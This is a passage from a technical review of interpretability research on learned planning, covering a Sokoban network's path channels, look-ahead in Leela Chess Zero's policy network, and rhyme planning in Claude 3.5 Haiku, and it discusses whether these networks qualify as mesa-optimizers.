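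Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) and looked for plans that could be drawn as arrows on the board. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square and from which side. Each probe received only the network's 32 activations at that square in one layer and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar probes that read the board directly. When they drew the predictions for a whole board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The 2024 study used a similar probe, which predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy.

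The routes also improve with more computation. Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of the network's later actions became more accurate during those ticks. Routes grew forward from a box in some levels and backward from a target in others, and several could grow at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, in which an algorithm works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet.

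Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists of examples. In one level, the arrows first marked a route that took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few ticks, they changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one of the routes switched to a different target. An agent that predicted the consequences of its plans would make such changes. But Bush and colleagues chose the examples from levels they had designed by hand, and the arrows don't show what caused the routes to change.

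The evidence that plans guide the network's actions is stronger. The vector of weights $w_k$ that a probe uses to recognize an arrow can also write one. Bush and colleagues added it to the activations $g$ at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which one box could reach its target by a short or a long route. They edited the network's activations so that the squares on the short route encoded "no box will leave here" and the box's square encoded a move towards the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the third layer succeeded in 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.1 per cent for random vectors of similar size. Edits to the first layer succeeded in 56.2 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for random vectors. Another 200 levels gave the player a choice between a long and a short walk.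 There, edits to the player's planned directions succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in every layer, while random vectors succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, with very large variation.

The 2024 study made similar edits on difficult standard levels. Editing a box's arrow changed the push in 49.3 per cent of cases, and the edits seemed to fail mainly when the new push would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck, the rate was 82.5 per cent. This bears on evaluation, because some process in the network appears to block bad pushes even when someone writes them into the plan. In most cases the network also returned to a better plan once the editing stopped, whereas the layered regression network could not recover from an overwritten estimate. But the researchers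 changed only the current square, so the network may have rebuilt its plan from what remained on the other squares.

Bush and colleagues also linked the plans to the benefit of extra computation. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five extra computation steps. The two measures rose together, and the benefit became reliable only when the plans were readable, as expected if the network used the extra time to improve its plans. But most abilities improve during training, so some correlation was likely anyway, and the editing experiments deserve more weight.

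### Channels that hold the plan

In 2024 the FAR.AI team behind the first of these probe studies concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They had found no sign that it held several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan had failed. They revised this view after looking at the weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that the plan can often be read directly from individual channels, without a probe. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches the square will probably be pushed right.

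They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into labeled groups. To test the labels, they edited the channels in 10,000 positions and counted how often the network switched to a move they had chosen.

| Channels | Number | What they mark | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Where boxes will go | 86.3% |
| Player movement | 10 | Where the player will go | 53.2% |
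| Combined paths | 29 | Two or more directions together | Not reported |
| Next move, at the player's square | 4 | The immediate next move | 98.9% |
| Next move, across the board | 4 | The immediate next move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player | Not reported |
| No label | 21 | Unclear | Not reported |

The next-move channels just pass the chosen move to the output, so their near-perfect scores are not very informative about planning. The score for box movement is more relevant, but it is only slightly above the earlier probe's 82.5 per cent. The improvement is clearer for the player's movement, where the earlier probe scored 20.7 per cent.

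The 59 path channels are the box-movement, player-movement and combined channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network depends on them to store its plan. At each step they set a group of channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board, which removed anything stored there earlier. The solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent when they zeroed the path channels and by 10.5 per cent when they zeroed the other 37. Part of the difference comes from the number of channels, but zeroing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent. The network evidently stores most of its long-range plan in the path channels.

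Some of the network's channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold moves further ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one has happened, and then the later push is transferred to the short-term channel.

### How the weights extend and prune a path

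First, kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the player activate a few path squares beside them. Other kernels then extend these fragments. Suppose a box is at the left end of a corridor and its target is at the right end, and a kernel passes 0.8 of each square's "box right" activation to the square on its right. (The number is invented, and the real network adds many other terms.) If the box's square has activation 1, the next three squares receive 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. A mirror-image kernel extends a path leftwards from the target until the two halves meet.

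These kernels encode part of how the game works, because a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a transition model, a model of how actions change the world. Separate kernels make turns by passing activation from, say, "box down" to "box right" at a neighbouring square. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so a path normally turns only when it can't continue straight. Negative contributions stop the path at walls and targets.

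Negative values can also remove an existing path. In a 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched a path grow backward from the target to a junction, where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight, then turned along a wall and ran into another wall. The activation there became negative, and the extension kernels carried the negative value back along the path. This weakened the path at the junction until the network switched to the other branch, which joined the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it.

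They repeated this intervention on positions from 512 levels, using cases where a path square had lost more than half its activation next to a square with a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions. The pruning mechanism is therefore well supported for distant parts of a plan but less so for its next few moves.

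### Two equally good routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can go down then right, or right then down, and both routes are equally good. By the second tick of the first pass, fragments of both routes are visible, and "box down" and "box right" are about equally active at the box's square. The extension kernels lengthen both routes at once, while the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another wherever they overlap.

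A simplified version with invented weights shows how this produces a choice. Let $d$ and $r$ be the activations for down and right at the box's square, and update both together:

$$d \leftarrow 1.3d - 0.4r \qquad r \leftarrow 1.2r - 0.4d$$

Each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the other, and down reinforces itself slightly more.

| Updates | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
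| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.61 | −0.13 |

In the real network, down has won at the box's square by the end of the second pass, and the extension kernels are still active in the third. Taufeeque and colleagues call the mechanism winner-takes-all. When they set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both routes stayed active, just as both numbers in the example would stay positive without the −0.4 terms. They also found extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts, and the same competition in most of them.

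This is the best evidence in any of these studies that the network considers alternatives, because it holds two competing routes at once and then drops one. The choice took two forward passes and was possible only because the network kept its activations from the first, so the process need not fit into one pass.

But the routes are equally good, and down wins here because of a fixed bias in the weights, so the level can't show that the network prefers better routes. In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues planted two unfinished paths in the network's activations before a level began. One path was 13 squares long and the other 7, and both stopped two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter had two, the network kept the shorter.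 So at least in this level, the network's choice depended on how soon and how strongly a path connected, not on its total length.

This rule normally favours short routes. Paths grow from the box and the target by about one square per layer, so the shorter of two routes usually connects first.

### A prediction about larger boards

If this account of the weights is right, researchers should be able to use it to predict where the network will fail and to repair it. The network's final stage accepts only 10-by-10 boards, but researchers in the 2024 study had replaced it with a much simpler readout that works on boards of any size. With this readout, the network solved some much larger levels but failed on others that looked easy. For instance, it could follow a zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 by 15, but no larger.

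On a 40-by-40 board, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the path activations fade after 10 to 15 squares, so they multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain and extend the plan by a constant. In the corridor example, the activation after 12 squares would be $0.8^{12}$, or about 0.07. Multiplying the kernel's weight by 1.2 raises the factor per square from 0.8 to 0.96, and the activation after 12 squares to about 0.61. Multiplying it by 1.4 raises the factor to 1.12, so activation would grow with distance until another part of the network limited it, and a false start would spread as easily as a good path.

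The real network behaved similarly. A factor of 1.2 let it solve a 40-by-40 level and zigzags up to 25 by 25. The main text of the 2025 paper gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. Multiplying all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The researchers could extend the network's range this far with a single number, which is good evidence that they had understood how it builds paths.

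### Whether it is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have shown conclusively that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Unlike the regression transformers, the Sokoban network chooses actions, using internal information about where boxes will go. If it meets the 2019 definition, it answers the objection that the regression results had little relevance to safety.

The network meets the definition's requirement of an internal search reasonably well. Its candidates are partial paths rather than complete solutions, and they share the same channels instead of forming a list, but the definition doesn't require a list. The 2024 team looked for several plans held at once and found none, but in the level with two routes, the network represents both at the same time. However, that level has only one box, and Sokoban is often hard because of the order in which the boxes must be moved. Taufeeque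 and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how the network switches between boxes, and nobody has yet shown that it compares whole solutions.

The search must also look for high-scoring candidates. In this network, the strength of a path's activation acts as its score. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the competition between directions selects paths by it. The network never has to add up a plan's total value, which may be why the 2024 probe for plan values failed. But activation also reflects a bias towards down over right and towards straight paths over turns. Small changes to an obstacle or the player's position can change which plan wins, for reasons unrelated to which plan is best.

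The hardest part of the definition to satisfy is the requirement that an objective function be explicitly represented within the system. Taufeeque and colleagues report finding a learned value function in the path channels. It omits the penalty of 0.1 per step that they used in training, and they note that the network's preference for short routes comes only from how quickly the kernels extend a path. A mesa-objective may differ from the training objective, so the missing penalty is not in itself an objection. The location of the preference is more of a problem. If the speed at which paths grow counts as an explicit representation of a preference for short ones, then a ball rolling downhill explicitly represents a preference for steep slopes, and the requirement excludes very little.

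The remaining element is an objective of getting boxes to targets. The network explicitly represents the positions of the targets in identifiable channels. Bush and colleagues found that it forms routes from boxes to targets even on boards with no player, although it sometimes loses them. But nothing in the known channels represents the requirement that boxes should go to targets. That part of the objective lies in kernels that start paths at targets and connect them to boxes, much as the regression layer's objective lay in the arrangement of its weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues are more cautious in their conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, than in their paper. They still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but they say they can identify only "sort of a value function".

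The 21 unlabelled channels might encode a more explicit objective. They are among the 37 channels whose wiping reduced performance by only 10.5 per cent, so they probably don't store much of the plan. But that experiment removed only what the channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the network could still recompute them from the board, so it could have missed a channel that scores plans afresh at every step. The labels for the path channels are also approximate. Predictions based on the objects on the board and future movements had a correlation of 66.4 per cent with activations in the box-movement channels and 48 per cent in the combined ones.

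A defender of the strong functional account doesn't need to resolve any of this. Bush and colleagues had shown, before anyone identified the kernels, that the network carries information about where pushes lead and that editing this information changes its behaviour in the expected way. The study of the weights also shows that the network rejects some of the routes it considers, so it searches rather than just looking ahead along a single line.

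On the weak structural account, the Sokoban network has most of what the tree network lacked: alternatives, a signal that strengthens or weakens them, and a mechanism that selects the strongest. This can reasonably be called a search, at least for the route of a single box. Whether the network is also an optimizer in the 2019 sense depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". On a strict reading, it is premature to call it one, because the preference that usually makes its routes short is not represented anywhere as a preference. A looser reading would justify the label, but would also make it harder to deny it to the deeper regression transformers.

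The strong structural account has less support. The planning layers are separable from the final stage that turns a plan into a move, since researchers were able to replace that stage with a simple readout. But within the planning layers, the same channels hold both the candidates and their scores, and the same kernels both extend and prune paths. An engineer could perhaps make the network push boxes to different squares by changing the target channels to mark those squares. A different kind of objective, such as keeping the boxes as far apart as possible, would probably require new kernels.

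## A chess network that looks ahead without external search

The Sokoban network can spread a decision over several passes because it keeps its activations from one move to the next. The network inside Leela Chess Zero (Leela), the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, can't do this. It runs a position through 15 different layers once and gives every legal move a probability. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers future moves during that one pass. Unlike the networks in the earlier studies, this one comes from a working chess engine, and the Leela team trained it to win games.

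### A network that normally guides a search

In normal play, Leela's network guides Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that builds a tree of possible continuations. The network supplies two kinds of estimate. Its policy head gives each legal move a probability, and its value head gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, goes down the tree again and again. At each position it follows the move $a$ with the highest

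$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. $Q(a)$ is the average value (the chance of winning minus the chance of losing) of the positions the search has reached through that move, and $c$ sets the weight given to the policy. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it in one forward pass, and the search updates the averages along the path to that position.

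Suppose that $c = 2$ and the search has made 100 tries. A quiet move has a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times and found an average value of 0.1. A sacrifice has a probability of 0.05, and the search has tried it four times and found an average value of 0.6. The quiet move scores $0.1 + 2 \times 0.6 \times 10/81 \approx 0.25$ and the sacrifice scores $0.6 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 10/5 = 0.8$, so the search tries the sacrifice next. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

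Leela also uses this search to generate training data by playing against itself. In each position, the policy head learns to match the share of tries that each move received. If the search in the example spent 80 per cent of its tries on the sacrifice, the policy's target for that move would be 0.8, even though the policy had initially given it 0.05. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Training therefore pushed it to produce in one forward pass the result that a search had taken hundreds of passes to reach.

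The studies of Leela's internals leave the search out and examine the policy network alone, playing whichever move it considers most probable. It is still strong. A bot that used only a slightly smaller policy network reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. (Sandmann and colleagues later ran their own bot with the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. It was rated between about 2100 and 2300, but it played only against other bots and chose its first five moves partly at random.)

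People often describe such networks as playing "without search", which can be misleading. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer on evaluations from Stockfish, a search-based engine, and it reached roughly the strength of Leela's policy network. An earlier version of the paper was titled "Grandmaster-level chess without search", meaning that the network played without an external search program. The phrase did not refer to what the network did internally, and a search had still produced the training data. The newer title is more accurate because the planning was done in advance, and amortizing it means spreading that computation over many uses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela team, likewise describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

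Whether a chess network plays without external search is a matter of degree. Jenner and colleagues note that such networks play better if a program tries every legal move and compares the value estimates for the resulting positions than if it follows the policy head. That program is searching one move deep outside the network, since it generates candidates, scores them and picks the best.

### Choosing positions that call for look-ahead

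Jenner and colleagues did not expect Leela to look ahead in every position, because people can judge many positions at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a record of the best play for both sides. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only response is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third in the line and White's second.

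To remove easy puzzles, the researchers used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 per cent and Leela gave each at least 50 per cent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply a high probability, so that the third move would not depend on a real choice by the opponent. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

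Activation patching also requires a second version of each position. The researchers generated a few hundred variants by adding or removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They looked for a variant in which Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10 per cent while the weak network's output hardly changed. In the example, the variant differs on h6, two squares up the board from where the rook lands. A shallow rule would mostly treat the two versions alike, so whatever distinguishes them inside Leela probably belongs to something more sophisticated. (Leela normally receives the seven previous positions as well. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to do without them, so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it.)

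### Following the third move through the network

Leela has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each token. The final probability of a move depends only on the activations at its starting and landing squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

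They patched activations from the altered version into a run on the intact puzzle, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, was only 0.55 when averaged across puzzles.

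The order in which the squares matter also fits look-ahead. The altered square has the largest effect in early layers, since nothing else yet distinguishes the two versions of the position. The landing square of the third move matters most in the middle layers, and the landing square of the first move matters most in the late layers. The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to matter, or that losing information about the opponent's best reply does not make the network rate the first move lower.

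Information at h4 can affect a move to g6 only if attention carries it there. When the researchers patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect. Each head has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ weights, which determine how much information each square takes from every other, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

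In most puzzles, however, this weight had a smaller effect, so the network must also have other routes to the right move. When the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, the other 4,095 weights together mattered more than this one. L12H12 seems specialized mainly for sacrifices.

Jenner and colleagues also looked for signs that the network computes the consequences of the third move. Of the network's 360 attention heads, they found 22 whose attention follows a knight's moves, 27 a bishop's and 29 a rook's. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could pass information about it to the squares it would attack. The researchers took the heads matching the piece that makes the third move and stopped them passing on information from its landing square, except to the square it would come from. They used only puzzles that continue past the third move, so that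 there were consequences left to compute. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

A probe provided the remaining evidence. It imitates the way L12H12 matches squares with one another. Given the landing square $t$ of the first move, it scores every square $y$ as the possible landing square of the third by

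$$h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_t + b$$

where $h_y$ and $h_t$ are the activations at the two squares, and $U$, $V$ and $b$ are learned. (A second probe of the same kind then predicts where the piece comes from.) After layer 12, the probe chose the right square in 92 per cent of new puzzles. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights managed 15 per cent, so most of the information comes from what Leela has computed and not from the probe. The figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line.

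These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, because information about a later move appears in a predictable place and the choice of the first move depends on it. They don't show how the network finds the later move. It might work through the moves in order or recognize a familiar mating pattern that includes a rook on h4. Recognizing the pattern would still count as looking ahead in the relevant sense, as it does for the grandmaster who plays a sacrifice at sight because of the mate it leads to. The network also had some help with the geometry of the game, because its input lists, for every square, which other squares some piece could reach from it in one move.

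Jenner and colleagues are careful about what they claim. They followed only the correct line in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

### Looking further ahead, and at a second line

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for both longer lines and alternative ones in the same network. He sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent captures on the square of the first move, and the third move lands somewhere else. In a 122 puzzle, the third move recaptures on the square of the opponent's reply. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. Head L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, while no single head had a strong effect in 122 or 123 puzzles.

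Patching the landing square of the fifth move, which is the player's third, also changed the probability of the first move in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, where the third move is another sacrifice, and almost absent in 11233 puzzles. In the 11223 puzzles, L12H12 carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. Cruz infers that the head responds to a capture followed by a move elsewhere, anywhere in the line. If he is right, the network reuses a routine for different stages of a line, although its layers have separate weights. But he acknowledges exceptions, and other heads played this role in other types of puzzle. For instance, L12H12 was more important in lines that end in checkmate, and a neighbouring head was more important in lines that don't.

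The evidence that the network considers positions up to seven moves ahead is much weaker. The seventh move is the player's fourth, counting the one the network is about to choose. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect that varied by puzzle type, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than a probe on a random network. Cruz himself places the seventh move near the limit of what the network can do.

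His work on alternative lines is more relevant to search. He looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and gave a high probability to a particular continuation after each. The two lines also had to have different landing squares, so that he could tell their effects apart. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles met all his conditions, and the groups he reports contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

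With the two lines labelled A and B, overwriting the landing square of B's first move made A's first move more likely. This is not very informative, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that damages B will help A. The more interesting result is that overwriting the landing square of B's third move often helped A as well. The network apparently held information about later moves in both lines at once, and the information about each line supported that line's first move. L12H12 seemed to process the two lines separately.

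This comes close to search in the narrow sense. The network has two candidate moves, scores each according to what would follow it, and picks the move with the higher score. But the evidence is thin. The effects were smaller than in the studies of single lines, and in half or more of the puzzles Leela was less evenly divided between the two moves than Cruz had intended. He also chose positions in which both moves remained attractive to the end, so the results are weak evidence about whether the network evaluates bad moves and discards them. Cruz concludes that he can't tell whether he has found true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

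### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

Sandmann and colleagues found that the moves Leela ranks highest at intermediate layers but later drops are often the right ones. They identified these moves with a method called the logit lens. For a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result through the policy head. The output shows which move the network would rank highest if it stopped at that layer.

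In one puzzle, Black can win with a knight sacrifice on g3 that leads to mate:

| Read after | Probability of the sacrifice | Most probable move |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before the first layer | 6.5% | Queen to f2 |
| Layer 6 | 26.7% | The sacrifice |
| Layer 9 | 19.0% | Queen check on g1 |
| Layer 12 | 28.0% | Rook to h6 |
| Layer 13 | 49.2% | The sacrifice |
| Final layer | 87.6% | The sacrifice |

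The network switches from one favourite move to another across its layers, rather than gradually becoming more certain of its final choice. Its playing strength also grows unevenly. In a tournament between policies read from different layers, ratings rose to about 1000 by layer 5, barely changed until layer 10, and then climbed to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

In other puzzles, an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten" puzzles and, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent. Nearly half the solutions end in checkmate. The same pattern appeared in other Leela networks.

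Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails in these positions and a cruder rule briefly happens to favour the right move. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Setting the same weight in L12H12 to zero again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. A probe found the third move's landing square with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. So the network represents the continuation and uses it, in that the winning move would have been even less likely without it.

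To test whether look-ahead was responsible for the solution at the intermediate layer, they selected 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the right move was still the favourite at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the one connection in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them. Also cutting the equivalent connection in a second head raised this to 44.4 per cent, whereas cutting the strongest other connection in each of the two heads removed the move from first place in only 7.5 per cent. The first two figures are lower bounds on how often look-ahead was needed, because the information may have other routes. Look-ahead was needed in a large share of the puzzles tested, but simpler rules may have been enough in the others, so the results don't show that look-ahead solved the forgotten puzzles in general.

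The network usually drops the right move very late. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it still ranked that move first after the last attention step. Only a feed-forward step remains after that, and it processes each square separately, so it can't bring in new information from elsewhere on the board.

To find out what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from a 2016 version of Stockfish that score a position for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a feature on average:

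$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi(m)$ is the probability the layer assigns to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in the feature if the player makes that move. If a layer assigns 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to one that reduces it by 40, its preference for king safety is $14 - 12 = 2$. In ordinary positions, the middle layers favour attacking the opponent's king and making threats. The late layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and limiting the opponent's threats.

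They then tried to reverse the shift. Using 10,000 ordinary positions, they calculated the average change in the activations after layer 13 that would make the network put more weight on limiting the opponent's threats. They moved the activations in the opposite direction at every square, by half the activations' typical size. With this single adjustment, which they had chosen without using any of the forgotten puzzles, the network solved 71.7 per cent of them. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6 to about 92.5 per cent, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Moving the activations in random directions had much less effect.

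This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the override. The 71.7 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks. Any change that makes the network more aggressive should help it solve more of them, whether or not an earlier layer had already found the solution. With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without it. The full network is still about 600 rating points stronger than the policy read from the layer before, so the final layer is not a defect.

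### An algorithm that doesn't decide the output

In thousands of these puzzles, Leela represents a short forced mate but doesn't play it. Someone who knew only about its look-ahead might have predicted that it would. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm in a network doesn't guarantee that the network will behave as the algorithm would. Their evidence supports this even if look-ahead was necessary in only some of the cases.

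On the structural account, this means that finding the parts of an optimizer is not enough to establish what the whole network does. The same was true of Barnett's imagined agent, whose outer rules chose which routine to run. In Leela, the look-ahead reaches a result, but other parts of the network then outweigh it. A researcher who identified what the look-ahead selects for would know one influence on the move but would still have to measure its strength.

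The strong functional account has a related problem. In a forgotten puzzle, information about where the right move leads raises that move's probability, as the account requires, but not enough to make Leela choose it. So we can say that Leela looks ahead in such a position, but not that looking ahead determines its move. Because the account concerns the role of the whole computation, a defender should probably let the verdict vary by position.

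The forgotten puzzles could also count in favour of search, because they include thousands of moves that the network favours at one layer and drops at a later one. Jenner and colleagues had not looked for lines that the network considers and rejects. But a search rejects a move because of what it leads to, and the override looks more like a general bias, since a single adjustment, identical for every square and position, removes much of it. The value head's ratings are another reason for doubt. When the researchers played the winning move and ran the network on the new position, the value head rated that position higher than the one after the network's own choice in 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles. The network therefore usually rates the sacrifice as better, but only in a separate pass after the move has been played.

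The value head gives an average winning chance of 21.6 per cent before the sacrifice and 75.6 per cent after it. A search that had found the win would value the position by its best move. The value head's estimate is instead close to 23.0 per cent, the average over all moves weighted by how likely the policy is to play them. In these positions, neither output behaves as it would if a search had controlled it.

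### Whether imitating a search requires searching

A network may reproduce the results of a search without searching, because training compares only the outputs and so rewards any method that gets them right. In the counter game, the program that divided by four and used the remainder matched the searching program in every position without comparing any moves.

Leela's network can't be running a copy of the search it learned from. When Sandmann and colleagues reran that search on their puzzles, it typically made more than 800 tries before it stopped, and each new position normally required a full forward pass. The network can't fit hundreds of forward passes into a single pass through its 15 layers, so it must get its answers with less computation. It might look ahead along a few promising lines, apply rules that summarize what searches usually find, or combine the two.

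There is some reason to expect look-ahead in the mixture. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes a network that pushes a pawn to trap White's rook on b3 when White has a pawn on b2, but not when that pawn is missing. A specific rule could cover this case, but a search is sensitive to countless such details. The compression argument from the 2019 paper therefore applies. It makes look-ahead more likely, but not necessary.

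In the forgotten puzzles, the search that supplies Leela's training targets would put an average of 93.1 per cent of its tries on the right move, but the network typically gives that move a probability of about 16 per cent. The training objective was therefore not at fault. Sandmann and colleagues think that such positions most likely never came up in training, and that the network applied a preference for safety that serves it well in ordinary games. External search corrects most of the errors. The full engine finds the right move in 53.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions, and in 92 per cent when limited to 128. The need for this correction shows that the network's internal process is not equivalent to the search it imitates.

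The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained had even less chance of copying its teacher, Stockfish, step by step, because Stockfish examines far more positions than Leela's search does. Because that transformer resembles Leela's network in design and strength, Jenner and colleagues say their findings suggest the *possibility* that it uses internal look-ahead or search. The resemblance doesn't support a stronger claim, because the transformers that find paths in graphs reached similar answers by different methods.

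## Language models that pick a rhyme before writing the line

Leela's network chooses a move in one forward pass. A language model writing a rhyming couplet runs a separate pass for every token of the second line, and the word that has to rhyme comes last. The model could improvise, choosing each word to fit the words before it and looking for a rhyme only near the end of the line. Or it could pick the last word first and then choose earlier words that lead to it.

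We can't tell from how language models are trained whether they choose a rhyme before writing the line or improvise one at the end. They learn to predict the next token of existing text, which seems to favour improvisation, but people who write couplets often have the rhyme in mind from the start, so a model that predicts the rhyme early should also be better at predicting the words leading up to it. The finished line is weak evidence too, because a model that improvises with a large vocabulary can usually find some rhyme.

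Researchers call the second method planning. In this report, it counts as look-ahead unless the model also evaluates the line it is working toward.

### One couplet, step by step

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To study how the model produced this line, the researchers used a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce a model's feed-forward steps with a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "rabbit". The researchers then traced which features promoted which others.

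| Position | Active features | What they promote |
|---|---|---|
| "it", the end of the first line | Words that rhyme with "it" | Possible last words |
| The line break | "rabbit" and "habit" | Later words in the line |
| Just before "like" | Comparisons | "like" |
| Just before "rabbit" | Saying "rabbit" | "rabbit" |

The "rabbit" features are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, and later passes can use them through attention. When the model is about to write "like", these features promote others that usually come before a comparison, which is a natural way to get from hunger to a rabbit.

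The researchers tested this account by suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model then wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changes the construction as well as the last word. They also suppressed both original candidates at the line break and inserted a feature for "green" taken from another poem, which made the line likely to end in "green". The same change at other positions had no effect.

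They then inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem about moonlight, for instance, continued "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One example they show as a success ends in "hare" after they inserted the "rabbit" feature, so that feature may represent the animal more than the word.

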